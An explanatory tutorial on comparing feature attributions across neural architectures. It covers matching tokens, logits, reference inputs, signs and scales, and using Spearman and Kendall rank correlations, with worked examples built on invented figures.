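# Comparing Feature Attributions Across Neural Architectures

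## Feature attributions and what a comparison between models measures

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. The model takes an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a row in a bank's table of customers, and returns a score. An attribution method gives each part of the input, called a feature, a number for how much it contributed to the score. Features can be pixels or patches of an image, words of a text, or columns of a table. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, and data scientists in medicine, finance and law use them on models too complicated to read directly.

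Most of this work examines one model at a time, but attribution scores can also be used to compare models. Two networks may both label a photograph "hummingbird", one because of the beak and the other because of the flower next to it. The comparison is more interesting when the networks differ in architecture, meaning their design rather than the weights they learn in training. A convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters over an image and builds larger patterns out of local ones. A transformer splits its input into pieces, called tokens, and mixes information among all of them at once. An LSTM reads a text word by word and keeps a running memory. Networks that process their input so differently may reach the same answer from different evidence.

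### The attribution vector

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines the attribution for a model $F$ at an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, relative to a reference input $x'$, as a vector $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of feature $x_i$ to the prediction $F(x)$. The reference input represents the absence of signal, such as a black image or a row of average values. It is needed because saying that a word raised a score requires some idea of what the score would be without that word.

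An attribution vector is also specific to one output. A classifier with ten classes produces ten scores for every image, and *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines separate attributions for each score. The same pixel may therefore have a positive attribution for "dog" and a negative one for "cat".

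*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes a feature's attribution from its causal effect, which is what would happen if somebody intervened on the feature. An applicant cannot infer the effect of a pay rise from a large attribution for income in a credit model, because a pay rise would probably change other features too.

### How the methods work

Suppose a classifier, model A, scores how positive a review is. For the sentence "the film is slow but gripping", its attributions towards "positive" might include 0.56 for *gripping* and −0.28 for *slow*. Several methods can produce numbers like these.

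**Integrated gradients**, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, starts from the gradient: the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly. The gradient at the input alone can mislead. Consider a network with one feature, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ for positive $z$ and 0 otherwise. The output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. With a reference input of 0 and an actual input of 2, the feature has plainly raised the output by 1, yet the gradient at 2 is zero. The remedy is to average the gradient along the straight line from reference to input, and multiply by the distance:

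$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, the correct value. The attributions always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$ (completeness). They also depend only on the function a network computes, not on how it computes it (implementation invariance).

**SHAP** comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated the features as the players and the prediction as the winnings. Write $v(S)$ for the model's expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. With $N$ the set of all $n$ features, the attribution of feature $i$ is a weighted average, over all subsets of the other features, of what $i$ adds:

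$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The weight is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With only two of the six words, for example, model A's score relative to the reference might be −0.24 with *slow* alone, 0.60 with *gripping* alone and 0.28 with both. *Gripping* then adds 0.60 if it comes first and 0.28 − (−0.24) = 0.52 if it comes second, which averages to 0.56. *Slow* adds −0.24 or −0.32, which averages to −0.28. With all six words, there are 32 subsets for each word, and the number doubles with every word added. Many shortcuts have been developed for this reason, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) surveys them. Some use sampling and work for any model, while others exploit the form of a particular model. For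 a linear model with independent features, the sum equals the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its average.

**LIME**, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It deletes words from the sentence at random, thousands of times, and records the model's output for each altered version. It then fits a small linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. For images, LIME switches off patches of similar pixels ("super-pixels") instead of deleting words.

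**Grad-CAM** is a method for images, and it works from inside the network. The last convolutional layer of a CNN holds a stack of feature maps, each a coarse grid that registers where some pattern occurs in the picture. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each map $A^k$ by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, add the weighted maps up, and set everything negative to zero:

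$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

For the older networks AlexNet and VGG-16, the result is a 14 by 14 grid, which the software stretches over the image. A transformer has no convolutional feature maps, but its last block holds one vector per image patch, so researchers arrange these vectors in a grid and proceed in the same way.

**Attention weights** require no extra computation in a model that has an attention mechanism. When such a model combines the words of a text, it gives each word a non-negative weight, and the weights sum to 1. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found evidence against reading these weights as importance. In one example, an LSTM-type classifier put much of its attention on the word *waste* in a scathing film review. They constructed a different set of weights that favoured *was*, left the rest of the model unchanged,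 and got the same score of 0.01. Across their tasks, the attention of these recurrent models matched gradient-based importance only weakly, though the match was much better in simpler models that average the words. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recounts the reply of Wiegreffe and Pinter, who argued that such results do not rule out attention as an explanation and proposed tests for when it can serve as one.

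A more basic problem with using attention to compare architectures is that many models have none. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, list thirteen attribution methods for image models, and all but the two that need attention matrices run on both CNNs and transformers.

### Signs and averages

Only some of these methods produce signed attributions. Integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME give *slow* a negative number if it lowered the score. Grad-CAM discards negative evidence in its last step, and attention weights are never negative. Older saliency maps take the absolute value of the gradient, which is why Ancona and colleagues left them out of their comparison. Many analysts take absolute values of signed attributions without much comment, because a heat map with one colour is easier to read. This preserves how much a feature mattered but discards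 whether it raised or lowered the score.

An attribution vector describes a single prediction, so people often average over many inputs to learn what a model relies on in general. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses the mean signed SHAP value of each feature over 2,000 examples, and also reports how often a feature's sign on a single example matches the majority. Ribeiro and colleagues instead build their dataset-wide importance from absolute weights. Signed and absolute measures can differ a great deal. A feature that contributes +0.3 on half the inputs and −0.3 on the other half has a signed average of zero and an absolute average of 0.3.

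Averaging attributions across inputs before comparing models is riskier still. If one model gives this feature +0.3 on the first review and −0.3 on the second, and another model does the reverse, both models have a signed average of 0 and an absolute average of 0.3, even though they disagree on both reviews. It is safer to compare the attribution vectors for each input and then average the similarity scores.

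### Three different comparisons

Papers that report "explanation agreement" often measure different things. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) holds the model fixed and changes the attribution method. If SHAP and LIME then rank the words of a review differently, the difference comes from the methods, because the model is the same.

Other studies hold the method and the architecture fixed and retrain the network. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, changed only such things as the random seed or the order of the training images, and found that the explanations shifted although accuracy hardly changed. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in such random factors, and compared attributions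 where two networks predicted the same class for the same input. SHAP estimates usually involve random sampling, which can also make attributions differ between retrained networks. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) varied the seed of the model and the seed of the estimator separately. Retraining generally made the bigger difference on two small datasets, while the estimator's seed made the bigger difference on two larger ones.

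Comparing architectures means keeping the attribution method and the inputs fixed while changing the model's design. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, does this with SHAP for tree ensembles, linear models and neural networks, and counts only cases in which the models make the same prediction. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, ask whether CNNs and transformers respond to the same parts of 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues instead measures how well each attribution method performs on each architecture, and two architectures could both get high scores while relying on quite different pixels.

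A low similarity score between a CNN's attributions and a transformer's does not by itself show that architecture is responsible. The two networks also started from different random weights, and the attribution method may behave differently on each. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025), a study of six attribution methods on two text classifiers, found that whether function words such as *the* get high attributions can depend on the method, the type of model and the random seed.

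### Why anyone wants to know

One reason to compare attributions is to choose between models when they look equally good or when one looks better than it is. Ribeiro and colleagues compared two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The first was more accurate on the test set (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on new web pages (57.3% against 69.0%), because it had learned from irrelevant text such as the word *Posting* in message headers. Crowd workers who saw explanations from both classifiers side by side mostly picked the second, whereas choosing by test accuracy would have favored the first.

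Those two classifiers were of the same type. Selvaraju and colleagues ran a comparable trial with two different architectures, AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16, though both were CNNs. Using only images that both models had classified correctly, 54 people compared the models from Grad-CAM-based pictures alone and rated VGG-16 ahead by 1.27 on a scale from −2 to +2. Both trials relied on people's sense of what a reasonable explanation looks like, which a similarity score doesn't include. A buyer can use the score to learn that two models differ, but somebody still has to examine how they differ.

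Auditing is another reason to compare attributions across models. Watson and colleagues describe pneumonia detectors that had learned to spot a metal token in chest X-rays. The token indicated which hospital had taken the X-ray, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals. An auditor can check whether a second model with a different architecture also relies on the token. Agreement between the models would not be reassuring, since both may have learned the same flaw from the same images. Thackshanaramana describes a different problem, in which two models both rate a defendant high-risk, but one model's attributions rank prior convictions first and the other's rank age first. The reason the defendant is given therefore depends on which model the court bought.

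Both motives reflect a more general curiosity about whether models that agree also rely on the same evidence. Thackshanaramana grants that this is natural to assume, since two models that make the same prediction for every patient are presumably using the same facts about the patient. Attributions offer a limited way to check this assumption. Apicella and colleagues caution that agreement between attributions concerns the evidence in the input and supports no causal claim about the models' internal computation.

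### A worked example

Here are the attributions towards "positive" for all six words of the review, from model A and two others. The figures are invented.

| Word | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| the | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| film | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| is | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| slow | −0.28 | −0.10 | +0.28 |
| but | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| gripping | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

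The absolute values in each column add up to 1, which simplifies later arithmetic. The signed values add up to 0.44 for A, 0.80 for B and 1.00 for C. If the attribution method satisfies completeness and each model's score for the reference input is 0, these totals are the models' scores for the sentence. With the cut-off at 0, all three models classify the review as positive. They therefore show prediction agreement, which means that they assign the same label even though their scores differ.

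The explanations for A and B are arguably similar, since *gripping* has by far the largest contribution in both and *slow* counts against the film in both. But the second-largest contribution comes from *slow* in A and from *but* in B, where *slow* has little more than a third of the weight it has in A. The weight on *but* could be because B has learned that the word tends to introduce the reviewer's real opinion, or just because the word was common in the favourable reviews B was trained on, and the attributions are consistent with both explanations.

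Model C is identical to A except that *slow* raises the film's score instead of lowering it. If we ignore the signs of the attributions, A and C are identical and B differs, but if we want to know whether *slow* lowers the score, A belongs with B.

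## Making two models' attributions comparable

The three models in the worked example were easy to compare because their attribution vectors covered the same six words, explained the same kind of score and had the same overall size. Real models with different architectures rarely meet these conditions, so an analyst has to match the features, the output explained, the reference input, the treatment of sign and the scale before computing similarity. A mismatch in any of these can produce a low similarity score even when two models rely on the same evidence.

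### Features

Each language model has its own tokeniser, which splits less common words into pieces. *Inseq* (2023), a toolkit for attribution in text-generation models, gives the example of "Explanation" becoming "Expl" and "anation". An attribution for "Expl" has no counterpart in a model that reads the word whole. The usual remedy is to add or average the attributions of the pieces to get one number per word, a step that *Inseq* describes as "often overlooked".

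Suppose model A's tokeniser keeps *gripping* whole, while model B's splits it into *gr*, *ip* and *ping*. Both tokenisers keep the other five words whole.

| Word | Model A | Model B, by token | Model B, summed | Model B, averaged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| slow | −0.28 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| but | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| gripping | 0.56 | 0.16, 0.24, 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.17 |

Summing the attributions for the three pieces of *gripping* gives B's earlier figure of 0.52, and *gripping* is the top word in both models. Averaging them gives 0.17, and *but* becomes B's top word only because B's tokeniser splits *gripping* in three. Averaging also breaks completeness, since B's six attributions then add up to 0.45 instead of the model's score of 0.80. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025), which compares transformers by their SHAP values, sums the pieces to keep this additive property.

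Summing is less suitable for attributions that cannot be negative, such as attention weights or absolute gradients, because a long or rare word scores higher just by being split into more pieces. Length matters even more with larger units, and *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages when it moves from tokens to sentences. The choice of pooling method does not always matter. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) pools the tokens of each example in a prompt by sum, by maximum, and by merging them before attribution, and finds similar results except for one attribution method on one task.

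Methods that work by deleting parts of the input, such as LIME and SHAP, can avoid pooling if the analyst deletes the same whole words for both models. This may also give better attributions. For speech classifiers, *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) reports much higher reliability from altering whole-word segments of a recording than from scoring finer units and pooling afterwards. Both models need the same approach, whether whole-word deletion or pooling, because a Shapley value for a whole word does not always equal the sum of the values for its pieces.

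Gradient methods need an additional pooling step for text, and the choice of pooling can change the results greatly. A network represents each token as a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding, and the gradient gives each number its own attribution. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared two ways of reducing these to one score per word: the mean, which keeps signs, and the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares), which discards them. They gave multilingual models an English sentence and its translation, and measured how similarly an attribution method ranked the corresponding words. Where one English word matched several foreign ones, they summed the foreign scores. For the method that multiplies each input by its gradient, the average rank correlation (1 for identical orderings, around 0 for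 unrelated ones) was 0.06 with the mean and 0.72 with the L2 norm, using the same models and sentences. An analyst who used the mean for one architecture and the norm for another could easily mistake the effect of pooling for a difference between the models.

Image models differ in grid size. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of patches, while the last feature map of EfficientViT has only 7 by 7 cells, as Nishankar and colleagues confirmed. Averaging each 2 by 2 block of the finer grid puts both maps on a 7 by 7 grid. Summing would give the same pattern, because all the blocks are the same size. Many people instead stretch both maps to the size of the picture. This turns the coarser map's 49 numbers into 50,176 pixels, most of them nearly identical to their neighbours, and a statistical test that treats the pixels as independent will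 greatly overstate the evidence.

A similar problem arises with tabular data, where one model may receive a customer's region as a single column and another as a separate yes-or-no column for each region. Summing the attributions of the separate columns gives one attribution for region, which can be compared with the first model's.

### The output explained

A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a function called softmax then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into probabilities:

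$$y_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

An attribution method can explain either the logit or the probability, but current methods generally don't clearly distinguish the two, according to *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024). The distinction matters when comparing networks, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

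Two networks that compute the same probabilities can appear to use a feature in opposite ways when attributions are computed for a single logit. Suppose both networks have one feature $x$ and two classes. The first computes logits of $2x$ for "positive" and $0$ for "negative", and the second computes $-x$ and $-3x$. The difference between the logits is $2x$ in both, so both give the same probabilities for every input. But at $x = 1$, with a reference input of 0, the attribution of $x$ to the "positive" logit is +2 in the first network and −1 in the second.

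Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the general result. The gradient of a probability with respect to a feature $x$ is

$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x} = y_c\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \sum_i y_i\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x}\right)$$

Adding the same function of $x$ to every logit leaves the probabilities $y_i$ unchanged, because they are normalized to sum to 1, but it adds that function's gradient to the gradient of each logit. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) had already pointed out that the training loss is also unchanged, so the loss alone does not push two networks toward the same function. Both arguments establish that logit gradients can differ between networks for this reason, but not how much they differ in practice.

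The drawback of probabilities is that they flatten out near 0 and 1. With two classes, the gradient of a probability $y$ equals the gradient of the difference between the logits, multiplied by $y(1-y)$. That factor is 0.21 for a model that is 70% confident and about 0.001 for one that is 99.9% confident. Lerma and Lucas therefore recommend probabilities for integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path, and logits for Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a single point. With two classes, explaining the difference between the logits avoids both problems.

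The attributions must also be for the same class. If one model labels a bird a sparrow and the other labels it a finch, attributions for each model's own prediction describe evidence for different conclusions. The analyst can choose one class for both models, such as the true class, or use only inputs for which both models predict the same class. The second option gives a cleaner comparison but leaves out the inputs on which the models are most likely to differ.

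### The reference input

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, trained a network on artificial data in which the outcome was $X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4$ plus noise, and $X_2$ had an average of 2. When $X_2$ is exactly 2, its attribution in a perfectly trained network is 2 if the reference input is all zeros, but 0 if the reference input is the feature averages. Both numbers are correct, but they measure the feature's contribution relative to different reference inputs. Changing the reference input can therefore move a feature from the top of the ranking to the bottom without any change in the network.

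A reference input of zero can also represent different images for different models. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that compute the same function on images of handwritten digits, but one takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Zero is black for the first network and white for the second, so integrated gradients with a reference of zero gave them different attributions. The attributions matched when the reference was a black image for both. Pretrained image models often take pixels on different scales, so it is safer to choose a picture as the reference and then apply each model's scaling to it.

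Blacking out the same pixels may not remove information equally well for two architectures. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of ImageNet photographs and tested ResNet-50, a CNN, on them. As more patches disappeared, the network predicted unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton" more often, presumably because of the pattern of black squares. With a quarter of the image gone, its predictions had little to do with what remained. A vision transformer can leave out the tokens for the missing patches, and when it did, it mostly kept its original label or chose a related one.

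The bias also affects attributions. Jain and colleagues computed LIME explanations for ResNet-50 with eight different colours for the missing patches, and the top features for different colours agreed little more than randomly chosen features would. This leaves no entirely fair way to run LIME on both architectures. Blacking out patches in both uses the same procedure but may disturb the CNN more, while dropping tokens suits the transformer but has no equivalent in the CNN. Retraining the CNN on images with half the patches missing reduced the bias, but the retrained CNN is no longer the model the analyst set out to compare. An analyst can at least try several fill colours and check whether the similarity score changes.

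### Sign and scale

An analyst must treat sign the same way, and at the same stage, for both models. If the three pieces of *gripping* had attributions of 0.40, −0.08 and 0.20, summing them would give 0.52, but taking absolute values first would give 0.68. Summing the pieces should normally come first, since the negative piece offsets part of the others. Discarding negative values, as Grad-CAM does, also differs from taking absolute values. In model A, *slow* would be irrelevant, with a score of 0, if negative values were discarded, but the second most important word, with a score of 0.28, if absolute values were used.

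The last step is to put the vectors on a common scale, because one model's scores may be many times larger than another's. Dividing each vector by the sum of its absolute values does this and keeps zero at zero. Heat-map software usually applies min-max scaling instead, which subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range. Min-max scaling is mostly harmless for maps without negative values but misleading for signed ones. A word with no influence would score 0.33 in model A, whose attributions run from −0.28 to 0.56, and 0.16 in model B, whose attributions run from −0.10 to 0.52. Neither method changes the order of the words, so rank correlations are unaffected, but measures that use the sizes of the attributions can change under min-max scaling.

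### The attribution method as a confounder

Even when all of this matches, a low similarity score may reflect the attribution method rather than the models. Sarpong and Commey list largely different standard methods for CNNs and language transformers. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients are common for CNNs. For language transformers, the main methods designed around the model are attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers, and relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network. Using each architecture's usual method would mix differences between methods with differences between models. Using one method for both is better, but a low score may still reflect the method.

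Gradient-based attributions can be less reliable on transformers than on CNNs. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) traces the unreliability to attention heads and the layers that rescale each token's numbers. *LibraGrad* (2024) finds similar causes in vision transformers and contrasts them with classical CNNs, whose simpler operations preserve the flow of gradients. A benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues tested whether the map's peak falls on the object. Integrated gradients and plain gradient maps scored well on CNNs but only 0.58 to 0.67 on several kinds of transformer, even though the objects were usually large and central, which makes the test easier. Grad-CAM produced a sharp peak in the wrong place on EfficientViT. A CNN and a transformer that both relied on the object could therefore receive quite different maps.

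With Grad-CAM, it may be unclear whether both models received the same method. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* that a transformer has no convolutional feature maps, so the analyst must choose a layer, one of several sets of numbers within it, and a way to weight and combine them. For a single ViT-B/16 network, these choices allow well over 100 plausible versions of Grad-CAM. Wall and colleagues computed many of them for one correctly classified photograph of a terrier. Some maps highlighted the dog, others its surroundings, and a few from the final layer were almost blank. The near-blank maps arose because the classifier uses only one extra token that summarises the image, so the gradients for the final patch tokens vanish.

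Few papers give enough detail to tell which version they used. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers. They found that 101 cited only work designed for CNNs, and 26 justified the adaptation or explicitly relied on a paper that did. Some choices matter little. For example, *LeGrad* (2024) reports only a slight difference from including the summary token in the gradient calculation. But the choice of layer alone can move the highlighted region off the object. A similarity score between a CNN's and a transformer's Grad-CAM maps therefore means little unless the report states which layer was used, which numbers were taken from it and how they were combined.

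*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) provided early evidence for text. It used a BiLSTM (an LSTM that reads the text in both directions) and DistilBERT (a small transformer). It covered attention weights and five attribution methods: LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (which compares a network's internal activations with those for a reference input), and two fast approximations of SHAP called Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. For 500 inputs from each of five datasets, it used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how similarly two methods ranked the words for the same model.

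Excluding pairs in which one method is built on the other, the methods other than attention had a mean correlation of 0.43 on the BiLSTM and 0.11 on DistilBERT. Attention agreed weakly with the other methods on both models (0.18 and 0.17). On IMDb film reviews, the correlation between LIME and integrated gradients was 0.65 on the BiLSTM and about 0.1 on DistilBERT, so a comparison between the two models could easily depend on which method the analyst picked. The models differed in pretraining as well as architecture. DistilBERT had been pretrained on a large body of text, while the BiLSTM started only with ready-made word embeddings. Agreement on the BiLSTM was also lower for sentence pairs than for single texts.

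Neely and colleagues were mainly arguing against the common practice of treating a high correlation with established methods as a sign that a new method, or attention, was trustworthy. If the established methods disagree with each other, at most one of them can be close to the ideal ranking, and the correlations do not show which one. There may not be a single ideal ranking either. When two words together make one sentence contradict another, it is unclear which word is more important. An extended version, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), again concludes that without a known true ranking, a rank correlation establishes only whether two rankings are similar. Likewise, a high correlation between a CNN's and a transformer's attributions is no evidence that either set is accurate.

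Koenen and Wright are more optimistic about the methods and blame most of the disagreement on different reference inputs. In their simulations, where they knew each feature's true effect, most methods tracked the effects closely once the inputs were centred on zero and sensibly encoded. Plain gradients and one form of relevance propagation were the exceptions. This supports matching the reference input carefully, but it may not extend to transformers that process text, because their data contained no interactions between features and their networks were simple.

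In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) argued for treating the attribution method as part of the result. They trained three CNNs to classify chest X-rays and measured how much each network's heat maps changed during fine-tuning, the later phase of training in which all of its layers adapt to the task. They measured this change by intersection over union, which is the area highlighted both before and after fine-tuning divided by the area highlighted at either time. They used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly in both phases. The order of the two most stable networks depended on whether the heat maps came from LayerCAM or Grad-CAM++, two variants of Grad-CAM.

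| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---:|---:|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |

The reversal is smaller than the table suggests. These averages give rare diseases extra weight, and tuberculosis, with 4% of the test images, accounts for more than half of the total. In the paper's own image-by-image comparison, InceptionV3 leads by just 0.019 under LayerCAM, which Elangovan and Ting classify as negligible, while DenseNet201 leads by a clear 0.127 under Grad-CAM++. That difference is still enough to support their main point, especially as the two methods are closely related. However, the study compares each network with its own earlier version and does not measure similarity between architectures.

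Elangovan and Ting largely accept the objection that attribution methods measure different things, so their disagreement is expected and even informative. But they think this strengthens their case, because if each method captures something different, a result from one method cannot support a general claim about the model. This seems right for comparisons between architectures too. Similar Grad-CAM maps, for example, are not enough to show that two models rely on the same parts of the image.

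The best safeguard is to repeat the comparison with several unrelated methods. Elangovan and Ting ask for at least two with different mathematical foundations. Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP would not qualify, because Grad-SHAP averages integrated gradients over many reference inputs. Neely and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between the two for the BiLSTM on film reviews. Integrated gradients and LIME are a better pair, since the first uses the network's gradients and the second uses only its outputs. Both still depend on a reference input, so the analyst should vary that input too. It is best to report each method's scores separately, because an average would hide any disagreement. If two architectures look similar under integrated gradients but not under LIME, the analyst has learned something about those methods on those models, but cannot yet say whether the models rely on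 the same features.

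## Rank correlation

Rank correlation is a common way to compare two attribution vectors that cover the same features and explain the same output. It measures how similarly the vectors rank the features, from −1 for exactly reversed orders to 1 for identical ones, and unrelated orders average 0. The two standard versions are Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau.

### Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients

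Spearman's coefficient measures how far each feature moves between the two rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$, and none of the $n$ features are tied, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation equals the ordinary linear correlation between the ranks. It depends on the squared differences in rank, so one feature that moves four places lowers it as much as sixteen features that move one place each.

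Kendall's coefficient looks at pairs of features. A pair is concordant if both models rank the same member of the pair higher, and discordant if they don't. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here are the ranks for the film review, using the absolute attributions of models A and B.

| Word | Rank in A | Rank in B | Squared difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
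| gripping | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| slow | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| but | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| film | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| the | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| is | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 10, so Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 60/210 = 0.71. Of the 15 pairs of words, 4 are discordant (*slow* and *but*, and all three pairs among *film*, *the* and *is*), so Kendall's coefficient is (11 − 4)/15 = 0.47. Both coefficients describe the same two rankings, so a Kendall coefficient of 0.47 in one paper doesn't necessarily mean less agreement than a Spearman coefficient of 0.71 in another.

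Kendall's coefficient is easier to interpret, because without ties the share of pairs in the same order is $(1 + \tau)/2$, or 73% here. Krishna and colleagues report this share as pairwise rank agreement. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses Kendall's coefficient for individual explanations, because it is more sensitive to local swaps, and Spearman's for overall trends. The choice often makes little difference to the conclusions. Neely and colleagues got similar results with both when they compared attribution methods.

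### The effect of unimportant features

Both coefficients give a swap at the bottom of the ranking the same weight as one at the top. *Film*, *the* and *is* hold only 8% of model A's total attribution, but they account for 8 of the 10 units of squared difference and 3 of the 4 discordant pairs. The disagreement over *slow* and *but*, which a reader would care about more, accounts for the other 2 units and one pair.

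The problem gets much worse with longer inputs. Suppose two models' attributions for a 200-word review have the same ten words at the top, in the same order. The other 190 words have attributions near zero, and their order is unrelated between the models. Of the 19,900 pairs of words, 17,955 consist of two unimportant words, and about half of those will be discordant. On average, Kendall's coefficient will be 0.10 and Spearman's 0.14, despite the identical ranking of the important words. Images have thousands of pixels, so the effect can be even larger.

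The order of near-zero attributions is mostly noise because the gaps between them are small. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives the formula $\Phi(-\Delta/\sigma)$ for how often two features swap places, where $\Delta$ is the gap in importance, $\sigma$ is the noise and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Among 1,325 pairs of correlated features from six datasets, those with a gap smaller than the noise swapped about a fifth of the time, while none of the 113 pairs with a gap at least three times the noise swapped. The formula was accurate for most gaps but overestimated the swap rate for the smallest, giving 40% when the actual rate was 18%.

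Adding irrelevant features can also lower the score. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) added noise features to biological data and found that the rank correlation with the original attributions fell as more noise features were added. The paper explains that the noise shuffled the exact ranks, while most of the real molecules stayed in roughly the same region of the ranking.

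Neely and colleagues give an example from SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews. They used several methods to explain DistilBERT's prediction for one sentence. The average Kendall correlation between the methods was 0.01, although the heat maps look alike at first glance and all except integrated gradients highlight the word *technically*. In a second example, the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was slightly higher, at 0.05, even though the methods highlighted visibly different words.

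These examples compare methods on one model, but the same calculation applies to one method on two models. Judging that two attributions "look alike" is informal, and a heat map makes them look more alike by showing all small values in nearly the same pale colour. Still, a rank correlation near zero over a whole text is weak evidence that two models rely on different words.

### Ties and signs

Attribution vectors often contain ties, especially at zero. Grad-CAM sets all negative values to zero, and LIME users often keep only a few features, leaving the rest at zero. Software may then break the ties by word order in the sentence, which is the same for both models and so inflates their measured agreement. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, found this kind of inflation in search results when software broke ties by document ID.

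Kendall's tau-b handles ties by reducing the number of pairs in the denominator. With $n_0 = n(n-1)/2$ pairs in total, of which $n_1$ are tied in the first model and $n_2$ in the second,

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(n_0 - n_1)(n_0 - n_2)}}$$

Suppose an attribution method gave *film*, *the* and *is* exactly zero in both A and B. Three pairs would be tied in both models, leaving 11 concordant pairs and 1 discordant pair, so tau-b would be 10/12 = 0.83. Breaking the ties by word order would give 0.87. Breaking them at random would give 0.67 on average, which equals tau-a, another version of the coefficient. Corsi and Urbano explain that tau-a is meant for measuring a ranking against a reference, and tau-b for cases where neither ranking is the reference. Tau-b is therefore better for comparing two models.

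The rise from 0.47 to 0.83 comes entirely from ignoring the order of three unimportant words. An analyst could get the same benefit by setting small attributions to zero before ranking, although the cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary. But if only one model has ties, tau-b cannot reach 1, even when the models agree on every other pair.

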